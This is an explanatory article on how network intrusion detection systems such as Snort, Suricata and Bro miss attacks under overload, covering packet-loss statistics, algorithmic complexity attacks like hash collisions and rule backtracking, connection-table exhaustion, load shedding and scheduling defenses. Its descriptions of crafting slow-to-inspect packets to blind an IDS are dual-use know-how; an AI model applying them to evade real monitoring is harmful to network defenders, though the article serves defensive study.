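An IDS that loses 3% of packets usually misses more than 3% of attacks, because recognising an attack often takes several packets. If a signature needs *n* packets and each is lost independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them arrive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten packets and a 3% loss, this is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. With the 16.7% loss from the queue example, it is 16%.

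| Packets the signature needs | Chance of receiving all of them at 0.4% loss | At 3% loss | At 16.7% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 97% | 83% |
| 3 | 99% | 91% | 58% |
| 10 | 96% | 74% | 16% |
| 100 | 67% | 5% | almost 0% |

An IDS may need more packets to detect an attack than the ones that contain the signature's text. The phf request fits in one packet, but the IDS may also need the packets that opened the connection and any data that came before the request. In many cases an IDS drops the entire session when key packets are missing, according to Napatech's *The Effect of Packet Loss on an IDS Deployment*. (Napatech sells network cards that it says minimise packet loss, so it has an interest in the subject.) A drop count doesn't include packets that arrived but became useless because others were missing.

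Restarting the IDS has a similar effect on connections that are already open. Leblond notes that Suricata can't properly analyse a connection if it starts reading in the middle. An overloaded IDS that is restarted therefore loses track of some of the connections it was following, and this loss doesn't show up as dropped packets.

The formula also holds only if losses are independent, but a full buffer or a stalled program can lose many packets in a row. Suppose an IDS loses 3% of its packets because it receives nothing for 3 seconds in every 100. An attack that sends ten packets within a tenth of a second will usually fall entirely inside or outside the gap, so the IDS receives all ten about 97% of the time, compared with 74% if the losses were independent. Bursts are therefore less harmful than scattered losses if short attacks arrive at random times.

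An attacker who causes the overload can time the attack to coincide with it. In the hour-long example, the average loss of 0.54% would give the system a 95% chance of receiving every packet of a ten-packet signature. During the 50 seconds when the buffer was full, the chance was 16%, though it may have been higher if the losses came in clusters. An operator therefore needs loss rates measured over seconds rather than hours to judge whether a deliberate attack would get through.

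### Comparing the model with measurements

To test the effect of packet loss, Leblond randomly deleted packets from a 445-megabyte recording of real traffic with a lot of malicious activity, then ran Suricata on what remained. He did this three times for each loss rate. He also checked how often Suricata could still extract files from the traffic, a feature analysts use to look for malicious software.

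| What Suricata had to do | Packet loss at which it failed 10% of the time | Packet loss at which it failed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | 3% | 25% |
| Extract a file | 0.4% | 5.5% |

If every alert had needed ten packets, Suricata would have missed 26% of them at a 3% loss, not 10%. By the formula, the measured results correspond to about 3.5 packets per alert at 3% loss and about 2.4 at 25%. This number should fall as loss rises if some alerts need more packets than others, because the alerts that need many packets disappear first. For instance, if nine alerts in ten needed two packets and the tenth needed twenty, the formula would give 9.9% missed at a 3% loss and 49% at 25%, very close to what Leblond measured. Many other mixtures would fit two measurements equally well, so this shows only that the results are compatible with the formula.

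Extracting a file usually fails if one of its packets is missing. The same calculation gives about 26 packets per file at 0.4% packet loss and 12 at 5.5%. A full-size packet carries roughly 1,460 bytes of a file, so these files would be about 38 and 18 kilobytes. Larger files would be much less likely to arrive complete. A one-megabyte file takes about 700 packets, and at 0.4% loss all of them would arrive only about 6% of the time.

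Leblond and Peter Manev, another contributor to Suricata, presented these results again at the SuriCon conference in 2019, according to Napatech. Leblond's slides give 0.4% as the loss at which a tenth of file extractions fail. Napatech's summary gives 4%, which is almost certainly a mistake, because it would mean that failures rose from 10% to 50% as the loss rose from 4% to 5.5%. Independent losses can't produce such a steep rise, whatever the mixture of file sizes.

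Leblond's test used traffic that he described as "a bit old", and the recording contained far more attacks than an ordinary network would carry. He also counted alerts rather than attacks. Since one attack can raise several alerts, Suricata may have missed a smaller share of attacks completely than the share of alerts it lost. Suricata was never overloaded during the test, because he deleted packets from a file at random. The results therefore measure the effect of scattered losses rather than the losses that a full buffer causes.

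Researchers connected with the US Army Research Laboratory and Towson University studied how much the pattern of packet loss matters. For *A Theoretical Exploration of the Impact of Packet Loss on Network Intrusion Detection*, Smith, Hammell and colleagues (2016) wrote a program called Packet Dropper, used it to remove from 0% to 100% of the packets in four recorded datasets, and ran Snort on the rest. They drew conclusions about the importance of the distribution of losses and the makeup of the traffic. A Towson thesis, *The effect of packet loss on Network Intrusion Detection*, used Packet Dropper to compare eight patterns of loss on five datasets, in steps of 5%. Random loss was one of three patterns that closely matched earlier publications, but the losses in the thesis's own experiments fitted a different pattern, called "capped". This presumably means that the sensor handles packets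 up to a fixed limit and loses the rest, as in the queue example. The thesis gives formulas for an upper and a lower bound on the share of alerts missed at each loss rate.

Two further experiments created packet loss in a working system. In *An experimental exploration of the impact of sensor-level packet loss*, Smith and Hammell (2016) used the program Pcapreplay to study how Snort lost packets and alerts, and found that a formula could closely predict alert loss from packet loss. In *An Experimental Exploration of the Impact of Host-Level Packet Loss*, Mateo, Hammell and colleagues (2016) found a similarly close fit for losses in the host. Operators could in principle measure this relationship for their own sensors, but it depends on the traffic, so a formula fitted on one network may not hold on another.

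Smith and Hammell's 2019 paper shows how much detection depends on which packets are lost. They wanted to reduce the traffic that remote sensors send to a central site, so they kept only the first packets of each flow (one direction of a TCP connection) and discarded the rest. They compared Snort's alerts on the remaining packets with its alerts on the full recording. Two of their six datasets give the clearest contrast. One came from a 2009 cyber defence exercise that pitted teams from military academies against professional network specialists, and the other was synthetic traffic from the University of New Brunswick's ISCX IDS 2012 dataset.

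| Dataset | Packets kept per flow | Data remaining | Alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 exercise | 8 | 23% | 0.58% |
| 2009 exercise | 4 | 20% | 14.65% |
| Synthetic traffic | 5,832 | 94% | 0.04% |
| Synthetic traffic | 4,096 | 93% | 23.43% |

Snort missed hardly any alerts in the 2009 data after losing 77% of it. If 77% of the packets had gone missing at random, even a signature that needed two packets would have matched only about 5% of the time. But removing 7% of the synthetic data made Snort miss almost a quarter of its alerts. Most of the missed alerts must have depended on packets between the 4,097th and the 5,832nd in very long flows, perhaps because a few connections raised the same alert repeatedly.

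Smith and Hammell chose which packets to discard, whereas an overloaded kernel discards whatever arrives while the buffer is full, including the packets that open a connection. The 0.58% figure therefore can't be used to predict what an overloaded IDS would miss. According to the same paper, even a small rate of packet loss sometimes severely affected detection in the group's earlier experiments.

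## Finding the inputs that cost most to inspect

Some packets take an IDS thousands of times as long to inspect as others of the same size, and in one published case over a million times. An attacker who sends these worst-case inputs can overload an IDS while the link is almost idle. Throughput figures don't rule this out, because they depend on the mix of traffic used in the test, which is usually ordinary traffic. An IDS that inspected a million packets per second in such a test can still fall behind on a link that carries 100,000 if enough of them are slow to inspect.

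### What an attacker can use up

Ptacek and Newsham list processor time, memory, disk space and network bandwidth as resources that an attacker can exhaust. The IDS logs what it finds, so a stream of trivial events can fill the disk and leave no room to record a real attack. An attacker can exhaust bandwidth by sending more traffic than the IDS's network card can handle. On a switched network, the attacker may be able to send this flood to the IDS alone, which keeps the path to the target clear.

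Exhausting a system's processor time may take very little traffic, far less than a flood, if the attacker finds an operation that becomes slow on unusual input. Ptacek and Newsham give the storage of IP fragments as an example. Many systems kept the fragments of an unfinished packet in an ordered list. For each new fragment, the system searched the whole list to check for a duplicate and find the right position, so every fragment made the next search longer.

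The largest IP packet carries 65,515 bytes of data. Splitting it into 1,480-byte pieces makes 45 fragments, and storing them takes up to 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 44 = 990 comparisons. Splitting the same data into 8-byte pieces, the smallest that IP allows, makes 8,190 fragments, and storing them takes up to 33.5 million comparisons, about 34,000 times as many. This growth is quadratic, so doubling the number of fragments roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

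Inspection time also varies without an attacker. In *Operational Experiences with High-Volume Network Intrusion Detection* (2004), Dreger, Feldmann and colleagues ran Bro on a Munich research network with about 50,000 hosts. On two traffic recordings, analysing web traffic in detail took 5.6 and 6.2 times as long as only summarising each connection. The time per packet varied more as the analysis went deeper. For groups of 10,000 packets to and from a web server, the standard deviation was 0.016 seconds when Bro only tracked connections and 0.060 seconds when it fully analysed the web requests. They therefore considered maximum throughput a questionable way to judge an IDS.

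### A hash table that turns into a list

Bro's port-scan detector looked for outsiders trying one port after another to find a service that answered. It stored each combination of source address and destination port in a hash table, which divides its entries among many short lists called buckets. A hash function turns the address and port into a number that determines the bucket, so Bro only has to search one bucket to find an entry. If the entries are spread evenly and the table adds buckets as it grows, a search takes about the same time however many entries there are. If they all fall into one bucket, the table becomes a single long list, as slow to search as the list of fragments.

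The probability that ten random entries all fall into the same one of 1,000 buckets is only (1/1,000)⁹, or 1 in 10²⁷. But Bro used a fixed, simple hash function, and its source code was public, so anyone could calculate in advance which entries would collide. An address and port together contain 48 bits and the hash value has only 32, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations for each hash value. To use them, an attacker has to forge source addresses, which some internet providers prevent.

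Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, tested this on a 450 MHz computer running only Bro's scan detector. Bro could normally process about 1,200 connection-opening packets per second, but only 24 when the packets caused hash collisions. Their slowest attack sent 50 packets per second, or 16 kilobits per second. That was about 4% of Bro's normal capacity, but about twice what it could handle with collisions. A faster computer would raise both rates without closing the gap between them.

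At 16 kilobits per second, Bro lost 31% of its packets. When Crosby and Wallach sent the packets in an order that made each search run further along the list, it lost 71%. Ten times the bandwidth raised the loss only to 78%. In a message to Bro's users, *Devastating DoS attack on Bro via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby gave the loss as 30–70% and said that Bro was completely overloaded in about seven minutes. The paper supports the loss figures, but the range isn't a margin of error, since the two ends come from different versions of the attack. Seven minutes is roughly how long Bro took to use all its processor time and start losing packets. (The paper's abstract gives six.)

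Bro lost packets in cycles. It fell behind until the kernel's buffer filled, then lost almost every new packet while it worked through the backlog. Once it caught up, the cycle began again with a longer list. An intrusion sent while Bro was working through a backlog would therefore have had a much higher than 71% chance of going unseen. Crosby and Wallach didn't send one, and the network was otherwise idle, so the packets Bro lost came from the attack itself.

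Their fix was a keyed hash function. The program picks a random key when it starts, and the key determines which entries share a bucket, so an attacker who has the source code but not the key can't predict the collisions. The attack depends heavily on knowing the exact function. Crosby and Wallach prepared about 90,000 strings that collided in version 5.6.1 of the programming language Perl, which took 6,506 seconds to store them. Version 5.8.0, which used a different hash function, stored the same strings in under two seconds.

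Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, a type of keyed hashing that guarantees a low probability of collision for any two inputs. On 12-byte inputs read from main memory, their fastest version processed 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for a simple function like Bro's. The slower speed adds about 0.12 microseconds per input, whereas each colliding packet had taken Bro about 42 milliseconds. In two Perl programs that did little except use hash tables, universal hashing changed the running time by at most 10% in either direction. They did not test a repaired version of Bro, so its packet loss under the same attack is unknown.

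A hash table can also stall an IDS when nobody is attacking it. Bro enlarged a table by copying all of it at once, which Dreger and colleagues found took hundreds of milliseconds when the table tracked hundreds of thousands of connections. Packets that arrived during the copying had to wait, and Bro dropped some of them. Copying a few entries with each new packet greatly reduced the losses.

### Rules that try every combination

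Randy Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, found a far larger slowdown in Snort. A Snort rule often contains several conditions, such as the string A, then B somewhere after it, then C, then D. If Snort finds A but the rest of the rule fails, it has to backtrack and try the next A, because a later one may lead to a match.

Suppose a packet contains three As, followed by three Bs and three Cs, but no D. Snort searches for D once for every combination of A, B and C, which is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. With 100 copies of each string, it searches a million times. Each search also takes longer in a longer packet, so the total work can grow with the fourth power of the packet's length, and doubling the length can multiply the work by 16. Stream reassembly makes this worse by joining packets. In one test, it doubled the length of the text that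 Snort inspected, and the inspection took almost 16 times as long.

About 8% of the more than 3,800 rules tested were vulnerable to some degree. The worst, a rule for email, made inspection 1.5 million times slower than the average for all ordinary traffic. It was about 233,000 times slower than inspection of ordinary email, which already takes longer than average.

The repair works because a search starting from a given position always gives the same result. If Snort has looked for D after the first C and failed, it will fail again, whichever A and B led there. Smith and colleagues made Snort record the positions where it had already tried each condition, a technique called memoisation. In the example, this reduces the searches for D to three. They also made Snort split rules into parts that could be checked separately, and skip a search if an earlier one had already covered the same text.

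The table gives the inspection time per gigabyte for traffic aimed at four rules, as a multiple of the average for ordinary traffic.

| Protocol | Ordinary traffic of this protocol | Attack, original Snort | Attack, memoisation only | Attack, all improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email delivery (SMTP) | 6.4 | 1,501,644 | 106 | 6.1 |
| Oracle database | 5.4 | 301,979 | 178 | 8.4 |
| Windows file sharing (NetBIOS) | 35 | 17,368 | 2,775 | 5.9 |
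| Reading email (IMAP) | 9.7 | 4,329 | 87 | 4.5 |

With memoisation alone, Snort still processed the NetBIOS attack packets 2,775 times slower than average traffic. With all the improvements, the attack packets took about as long as ordinary packets of the same protocol, or less. The change added less than 0.1% to Snort's memory use, and Snort's developers adopted it.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether real attacks could get past Snort while it was busy with a separate stream of email packets that were slow to inspect. They launched 300 copies of an attack used by the Nimda worm, one per second, on a network with 10 megabits per second of background traffic.

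| Costly packets sent | Attacks detected, original Snort | Attacks detected, repaired Snort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 of 300 | not tested |
| Two every 60 seconds | 220 of 300 | not tested |
| Two every 15 seconds | 6 of 300 | not tested |
| One every 3 seconds | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Twenty at the start | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |

(The paper's text gives 222 rather than 220 for the second row.) One packet every three seconds is 4 kilobits per second, less than a thousandth of the background traffic. Snort's only alert about the packets that were slow to inspect was an occasional port-scan warning. The other sign of trouble was high processor use.

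The setup made the Nimda attacks unusually easy to miss, because each one arrived a byte at a time, with a second between packets. Snort needed every piece to detect an attack, so losing traffic briefly at any point could make it miss the attack. It would have missed a single-packet attack only if that packet arrived while it was losing traffic. Snort still detected all 300 attacks when nothing else was slowing it down, so the slow-to-inspect packets caused the misses.

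### Costly inputs that remain after the repair

Snort saves time by first checking each packet for the longest string from each rule, then running only the rules whose string it finds. In one test, ordinary email packets made Snort run an average of 3.3 rules each. Smith and colleagues filled packets with these strings, which made Snort run an average of 230 rules per packet, none of which matched. This attack, which they call a partial-match attack, works without making any single rule backtrack, so memoisation doesn't prevent it.

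For email, these packets took 80 times as long to inspect as average traffic. For the Oracle database protocol, which has many rules with complicated patterns, they took 5,517 times as long, and for web servers only 1.7 times. Smith and colleagues built most of the packets by hand or with simple tools, and they thought a determined attacker might do better. They believed better algorithms could reduce the problem but not remove it. Snort is fast because a quick check clears most harmless packets, but a packet the check doesn't clear will always take longer to inspect, even if it isn't an attack.

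Another approach is to compile all the patterns into a single automaton, a table of states that reads each byte once and never backtracks. Combining many rules can take an exponential amount of memory, so some systems build the table piece by piece as traffic arrives. Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker might then be able to force the IDS to build a new piece for every byte, which would use both time and memory.

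It is difficult to find every input that is slow to inspect in advance of an attack. Smith and colleagues suggest comparing the worst case of each critical algorithm with its average case, but they admit that this knowledge is hard to obtain and often comes from ad hoc work. A simple first test is to vary the size of an input. If doubling the number of headers, fragments or repeated strings quadruples the inspection time, an attacker may be able to exploit the part of the program that handles them.

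### What a time limit changes

Suppose an ordinary packet takes 10 microseconds to inspect, so one processor core can inspect 100,000 per second. A packet that takes 1.5 million times as long occupies the core for 15 seconds. An attacker can keep the core busy indefinitely by sending four such packets per minute, which is 800 bits per second if each packet is 1,500 bytes long.

If the IDS spends at most 1 millisecond inspecting each packet, the attacker needs to send 1,000 slow-to-inspect packets per second, or 12 megabits per second, to occupy the core. This is 15,000 times as much traffic as before, but still only 1% of the 100,000 packets per second that the core can ordinarily handle. If the attacker can send such packets, the core's guaranteed capacity is only 1,000 packets per second.

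The limit also misses some packets that are slow to inspect. The email packets from the partial-match attack would take 0.8 milliseconds each, 80 times as long as ordinary packets. About 1,250 per second would occupy the core without any of them reaching the limit, so a count of cut-off packets would stay at zero. Lowering the limit would catch these packets but also cut off more of the legitimate ones.

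Every packet that reaches the limit is only partly inspected, and someone has to decide whether it passes (a later section discusses this choice). Smith and colleagues preferred to improve the algorithm because a better algorithm speeds up inspection without reducing detection, while a monitor that aborts slow operations leaves gaps in detection. How much a gap matters depends on the program. Crosby and Wallach describe a domain name server that gives up after searching 100 entries in a bucket and acts as if the name weren't stored. The server can look the name up elsewhere, but a passive IDS has no other source for a connection's record.

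### Filling the connection table

Neither keyed hashing nor memoisation limits how many connections an IDS has to store. In Crosby and Wallach's test, Bro used about 500 bytes of memory for each random connection-opening packet, even without hash collisions. At 1,200 packets per second, which is only 400 kilobits per second of traffic, Bro would have filled 4 gigabytes in less than two hours.

Dreger and colleagues show that ordinary traffic can have the same effect. They ran Bro on a six-day recording of the packets that open and close TCP connections, with memory limited to 1 gigabyte. Bro crashed after two and a half days. The rate of new connections hadn't risen, but Bro had kept the records of many old ones. It removed a record only when it had evidence that the connection had closed properly. It had no general time limit for established connections, because its designers didn't want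 attackers to exploit one.

That evidence can be missing because a host never closes the connection or because the IDS loses the closing packets. An IDS that drops packets under load may therefore keep state for connections that have ended, so a shortage of processor time can cause a shortage of memory.

In a second run, Dreger and colleagues made Bro discard inactive connections and switched on its scan detector. The detector stored every pair of hosts that had communicated and never deleted any, and Bro reached the memory limit after just over four days. Both runs used recorded traffic, but the team also reports a crash on a live system with 1 gigabyte of memory. A programmer had introduced a small memory leak into the code that checks whether an address is local, and on a busy network the leak crashed Bro within two hours.

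The obvious fix is to discard the record of any connection that has been silent for a certain time. With a limit of 30 minutes, the number of stored connections stopped growing and rose and fell with the number of new ones. But an attacker can still evade detection by staying silent for longer than the limit. Ptacek and Newsham named this the "Sneakers" attack, after the film.

An IDS can delete an active connection's record for inactivity if it can't see the activity. Dreger and colleagues' recording contained no data packets between the opening and the close of each connection, so every connection appeared inactive and the 30-minute inactivity limit became a maximum lifetime. The same happens on a live network if the packet filter captures only the opening and closing packets, as Paxson's generally did for web traffic.

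An attacker may not need to wait, because a flood of meaningless connections can force the IDS to discard older ones, including the one that carries the attack, as Ptacek and Newsham note. According to Dreger and colleagues, Snort at the time deleted five connections at random whenever it reached its memory limit. Suppose a table holds 100,000 connections and the IDS deletes one at random for each new arrival. After another 100,000 arrivals, an existing connection has a 37% chance (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰) of still being in the table.

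The memory limit keeps the IDS running, but how long the IDS remembers a connection then depends on how much traffic an attacker sends. Ptacek and Newsham point out that garbage collection, which automatically reclaims memory that a program appears not to need, can also discard data that the IDS still needs.

Keeping records too long also causes errors. A new connection can use the same addresses and ports as one that has just closed. If the IDS still has the old record, it applies the old sequence numbers to the new connection and may be unable to follow it. But the IDS can't safely discard a record every time it sees a message closing the connection, because the message may be forged. Some hosts ignore forged closing messages and continue the connection after the IDS has stopped reading it.

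Dreger and colleagues also reduced the memory that Bro needed for each connection. A full record took at least 240 bytes, and 6 to 8 kilobytes if Bro was decoding web requests. In a two-hour recording, 21% of TCP connections were unanswered attempts, many of them from scans. The researchers changed Bro to store only 36 bytes per connection until both sides had sent a packet, which halved the memory used for connections in that recording. This helps against scans and floods that get no reply, but an attacker can still make Bro create full records by connecting to machines that answer. The change also made Bro interpret some connections differently.

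The more state an IDS discards, the less memory and processor time it uses, and the more attacks it can miss. Dreger and colleagues let each site choose its time limits, partly so that an attacker with the source code wouldn't know them. This makes it harder to time an attack precisely, but an attacker willing to wait several hours may not need to know the exact limit.

### Similar flaws in 2026

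More than twenty years after Crosby and Wallach's paper, Suricata's developers are still fixing flaws of this kind. In January 2026, they disclosed two in the code that handles web traffic. *CVE-2026-22263* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes one that made the work of reading request headers quadratic when the headers arrived over several packets. It affected versions from 8.0.0 until 8.0.3 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-22261* (2026) describes "severe slowdowns" in the handling of XFF, a header that records the original sender's address when a request passes through a proxy. Versions 7.0.14 and 8.0.3 fixed this flaw, and operators could also avoid it by turning off XFF support.

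Three more quadratic flaws followed on 2 April:

- Specially crafted traffic could slow down the inspection of reassembled streams. Versions 7.0.15 and 8.0.4 fixed this, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31933* (2026).
- Searching email messages for web addresses could become very slow. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31934* (2026) lists versions 8.0.0 to 8.0.3 as affected and 8.0.4 as the fix.
- Storing data from DCERPC, a protocol that lets programs call functions on other machines, could also slow Suricata down. This affected versions before 7.0.15, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31937* (2026).

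DCERPC also provides an example of memory exhaustion. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22258* concerns fragments that Suricata stored without any limit until it ran out of memory.

These entries confirm that the flaws existed, but neither they nor the severity ratings show how large the slowdown is or how much traffic is needed to cause it. Red Hat, which distributes Linux software, rates the email flaw (*CVE-2026-31934*) as important and the header flaw (*CVE-2026-22263*) as moderate, and warns of denial of service in both cases. The numerical scores for the slowdowns count only the loss of Suricata's own availability and record no effect on the confidentiality or integrity of data. They leave out the main danger for a passive IDS, which is that an attack on another machine goes unseen while Suricata is busy.

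The header and email flaws first appeared in Suricata 8.0.0. An operator who had checked version 7 for resource-intensive inputs and then upgraded would have missed these two, so operators have to repeat the check with each major version.

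## Deciding what to skip and what to record when the inspector cannot keep up

An overloaded IDS cannot inspect all traffic, but the operator can influence which traffic it misses. Load shedding means deliberately skipping some traffic so that the IDS can inspect the rest. Without it, the kernel discards whatever arrives while the buffer is full.

### Losing whatever arrives when the buffer is full

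When an overloaded inspector's buffer fills, the packets it loses are usually ones that arrived after those that caused the overload. In *Predicting the Resource Consumption of Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Dreger, Feldmann and colleagues ran Bro on a busy link with settings that overloaded the processor in short peaks. A 20-megabyte buffer absorbed one peak in which Bro took 2.5 seconds to process one second of traffic. The first loss followed a peak of more than four seconds. Bro inspected the packets that caused that peak, but lost others six seconds of traffic later, when the buffer filled.

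Under this policy, the IDS still inspects some traffic of every kind. An attacker who has overloaded it can repeat an attack until one copy goes uninspected, although the earlier copies may raise alerts.

Papadogiannakis, Polychronakis and Markatos (2010), in *Improving the Accuracy of Network Intrusion Detection Systems Under Load*, measured how many alerts Snort missed as traffic sped up. They added 120 short recordings of real attacks to a one-hour recording from an educational network and replayed the mixture at different speeds. With no packets dropped, Snort raised 2,252 alerts, 276 of them for the added attacks. At 500 megabits per second, the kernel dropped 15% of packets and Snort missed 18% of alerts. Even at 400 megabits per second, Snort missed 16 alerts when 0.096% of packets were lost. Repeating a run at the same speed produced a different set of alerts each time.

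Losing whole connections does less damage than losing scattered packets. CoMo, a monitoring system that Papadogiannakis and colleagues review, can shed load by randomly sampling either packets or flows. In the earlier queue example, a ten-packet signature had a 16% chance of arriving complete when 16.7% of packets were lost at random. If the IDS skipped 16.7% of connections instead, that chance would rise to 83%. However, the reduction in load is harder to predict, because a few long connections carry much of the traffic.

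### Skipping a class of traffic

Paxson's example of load shedding in *Overload attacks* was to stop capturing web traffic, which made up a high proportion of the total, so that all other traffic stayed fully visible. But he also pointed out that an attacker who knows what the monitor skips can launch an attack there. The attacker overloads the IDS, waits for it to stop reading web traffic, and sends the phf request. If the IDS were losing packets at random, it might still detect the attack, but it can't when it skips all web traffic.

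An operator can also decide in advance which analyses to leave out, so that overload happens less often. Dreger and colleagues wrote a tool, nidsconf, that runs Bro on a sample of a site's traffic, measures the resources each type of analysis uses, and lists combinations that the machine should be able to handle. It doesn't estimate how many attacks each combination would detect, which can't be determined from past traffic. If an analysis is left out permanently, attacks that only it would detect always go unnoticed, so an attacker can use them without overloading the system.

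### Inspecting only the start of each connection

Many attacks can be detected early in a connection. In the recording that Papadogiannakis and colleagues used, 90% of alerts came from the first 30 packets of a connection. The opening packets also matter because 4,627 of Snort's 9,276 rules applied only to established connections. If Snort missed the opening exchange, none of those rules could match.

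Long connections account for a large share of the packets but few of the alerts. Papadogiannakis and colleagues therefore made Snort ignore each connection after a fixed number of packets:

| Packets inspected per connection | Snort's throughput (megabits per second) | Alerts raised |
|---|---|---|
| All | 560 | 2,252 |
| 50,000 | 675 | 2,251 |
| 10,000 | about 870 | 2,247 |
| 100 | 2,033 | about 95% |

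A fixed limit skips packets even when the IDS has time to inspect them. Selective discarding, the paper's main proposal, adjusts the limit to the load. After every group of packets, Snort compares the time it spent processing them with the time they took to arrive. The target is to keep processing time below 95% of arrival time. Suppose 10,000 packets arrive in one second and take 1.25 seconds to process. Snort needs to save 0.30 seconds, or 24% of the work, so it should skip 2,400 of the next 10,000 packets. If the kernel dropped more than that, Snort uses the larger number. It counts how many packets belong to connections of each length to work out how far to lower the limit. When the load falls below 80%, it raises the limit again.

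| Traffic speed (megabits per second) | Packets the kernel dropped, ordinary Snort | Alerts missed, ordinary Snort | Alerts missed, selective discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 900 | 46% | about half | 3.7% |

Snort did better with selective discarding than without it, even though it inspected fewer packets. The skipped packets came from only 0.42% of connections at the highest speed, whereas random drops affected far more connections.

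Snort still has to receive each packet and look up its connection before it can skip the packet. Special hardware can discard packets before they reach the program. *Hardware Acceleration of Intrusion Detection* (2018) reports that in a test of Suricata, uncontrolled packet loss pushed the detection rate below 80% just above 4 gigabits per second. With controlled discarding in hardware, the rate fell below 80% only above 12 gigabits per second.

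With selective discarding, Snort also raised all 276 of the added alerts at every speed. But it could detect those attacks from the first 20 packets of each connection, so they were the kind this policy handles best. An attacker who knows the rule can fill a connection with harmless requests and send the attack once Snort has stopped reading. Papadogiannakis and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that many services close the connection after each transaction, that an IDS could detect the repetition, and that an attacker can already beat an overloaded Snort by trying repeatedly. The first point doesn't apply to web traffic, because HTTP allows many requests in one connection. Selective discarding therefore lets an informed attacker get web attacks past the IDS reliably, without depending on repeated attempts.

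Reconnecting to avoid the limit doesn't help the attacker, since Snort treats each new connection as a new one and inspects its first packets.

### How far secrecy can help

Paxson answered his own objection with the point mentioned earlier, that an attacker is unsure how much the monitor can handle and how busy it is. Keeping the policy script secret also helps, because it hides which events cause the most work. But he admitted that Bro's fixed packet filter made it particularly easy to send packets that Bro would have to read.

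Secrecy has some value against an attacker who has one chance and can't risk an alert. A passive IDS sends no reply, so the attacker can't easily check a guess. But an attacker who is unsure can overshoot. To be sure of flooding an IDS that might inspect either one million or ten million packets per second, the attacker has to plan for ten million, which takes a lot of bandwidth. With inputs that are slow to inspect, the same tenfold margin might mean sending only 40 kilobits per second instead of 4.

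An attacker who doesn't know the limit on connection length can also overshoot it quickly. Fifty thousand full-size packets carry about 73 megabytes of data, which takes six seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Ten times as many take a minute. The extra traffic makes the attack easier to notice only if someone is monitoring the network.

A random choice is more robust than a secret setting because it works even if the attacker knows the rule. Suppose an overloaded IDS uses a random key to choose one in ten long connections to inspect to the end, and skips the later part of the rest. An attack late in a long connection has a 90% chance of going unseen, but an attacker who needs ten such connections has only a 35% chance of going unseen in all of them. Random selection does little against an attack that has to succeed only once, but the operator can calculate the risk, which isn't possible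 when the defense depends on the attacker misjudging the processor.

### Serving the cheapest packets first

A limit on connection length counts packets without accounting for how long each one takes to inspect. If an attacker opens many connections and puts a slow-to-inspect packet at the start of each, Snort will inspect all of those packets and skip other people's traffic to keep up. *SurgeProtector* (Atre, Sadok and colleagues, 2022) puts a scheduler in front of the slow parts of an inspector to choose which waiting packet to process next, based on how long each will take.

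The *displacement factor* measures the harm from an attack as the innocent traffic displaced divided by the attack bandwidth used. If *o*(*r*) is the rate of innocent traffic that gets through while the attacker sends at rate *r*, the factor is the maximum of (*o*(0) − *o*(*r*)) / *r* over all attack rates. A factor of 5 means that the attacker can displace five bits of innocent traffic with each bit of attack traffic.

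Suppose innocent packets contain 8,000 bits and take 8 microseconds each to inspect, and the IDS is already at full capacity. An attacker adds a packet of 800 bits that takes 800 microseconds. If the IDS serves packets in order of arrival, it inspects the attack packet instead of 100 innocent packets. The attacker has displaced 800,000 bits with 800, a factor of 1,000. This factor has no upper limit under in-order service, because the attacker can keep raising it by making the packet smaller or slower to inspect.

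SurgeProtector serves the packet with the lowest processing time per bit first. The innocent packets need 0.001 microseconds per bit and the attack packet needs 1, so the attack packet waits until no innocent packet is left in the queue. When innocent traffic fills the inspector's capacity, the queue always holds an innocent packet, so the attack packet is never processed and displaces no innocent traffic.

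The attacker can try to get ahead of innocent packets by sending packets that take less time per bit to process. An attack packet of *s* bits that takes *c* microseconds to process can only displace innocent packets that need at least *c*/*s* microseconds per bit. In *c* microseconds, the IDS could have processed at most *c* ÷ (*c*/*s*) = *s* bits of those packets. Attackers therefore displace no more bits than they send, and the factor can't exceed 1. To take 800 microseconds from the innocent traffic in the example, the attacker would have to send at least 800,000 bits, which is an ordinary flood with no advantage from slow inputs.

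Atre and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that the factor can't exceed the share of capacity that innocent traffic uses. If innocent traffic keeps the IDS half busy, the limit is 0.5, because the attacker must first use up the spare half.

Two better-known methods work less well. Fair queueing gives each connection or sender an equal share of processing time, but an attacker can get more shares by opening many connections or forging many source addresses, so the factor has no upper limit, as when packets are served in order of arrival. Serving the packet with the shortest processing time first limits the factor but ignores packet size. An attacker could send 512-bit packets that take just under 8 microseconds, and each would displace an innocent packet of 8,000 bits, a factor of almost 16.

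Atre and colleagues simulated the best possible attack on two parts of Pigasus, an open-source IDS that does some of its work on a programmable chip. One part reassembles TCP streams, storing out-of-order packets in a list that it has to search. The other checks packets against complete rules after a fast first filter. The highest displacement factors were:

| Which packet goes first | Stream reassembly | Rule matching |
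|---|---|---|
| The one that arrived first | 313 | 82 |
| Equal shares for each connection | 278 | 75 |
| The one with the shortest processing time | 11 | 3 |
| The one with the lowest processing time per bit | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Atre and colleagues also ran attacks against Pigasus itself. With 10 gigabits per second of innocent traffic, an attack of 0.1 gigabits per second on stream reassembly displaced about 5.9 gigabits per second of it. With SurgeProtector, no attack rate they tried displaced more than 0.11 gigabits per second, a reduction of at least 98%. For attacks on rule matching, SurgeProtector reduced the largest loss from 5.7 to 0.4 gigabits per second, or by 93%. Overall, they report that it reduced the loss of innocent traffic by 90 to 99%. Their attack on rule matching repeated the slowest packet they found in their recordings. Someone who designed a packet for the purpose might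 find a slower one.

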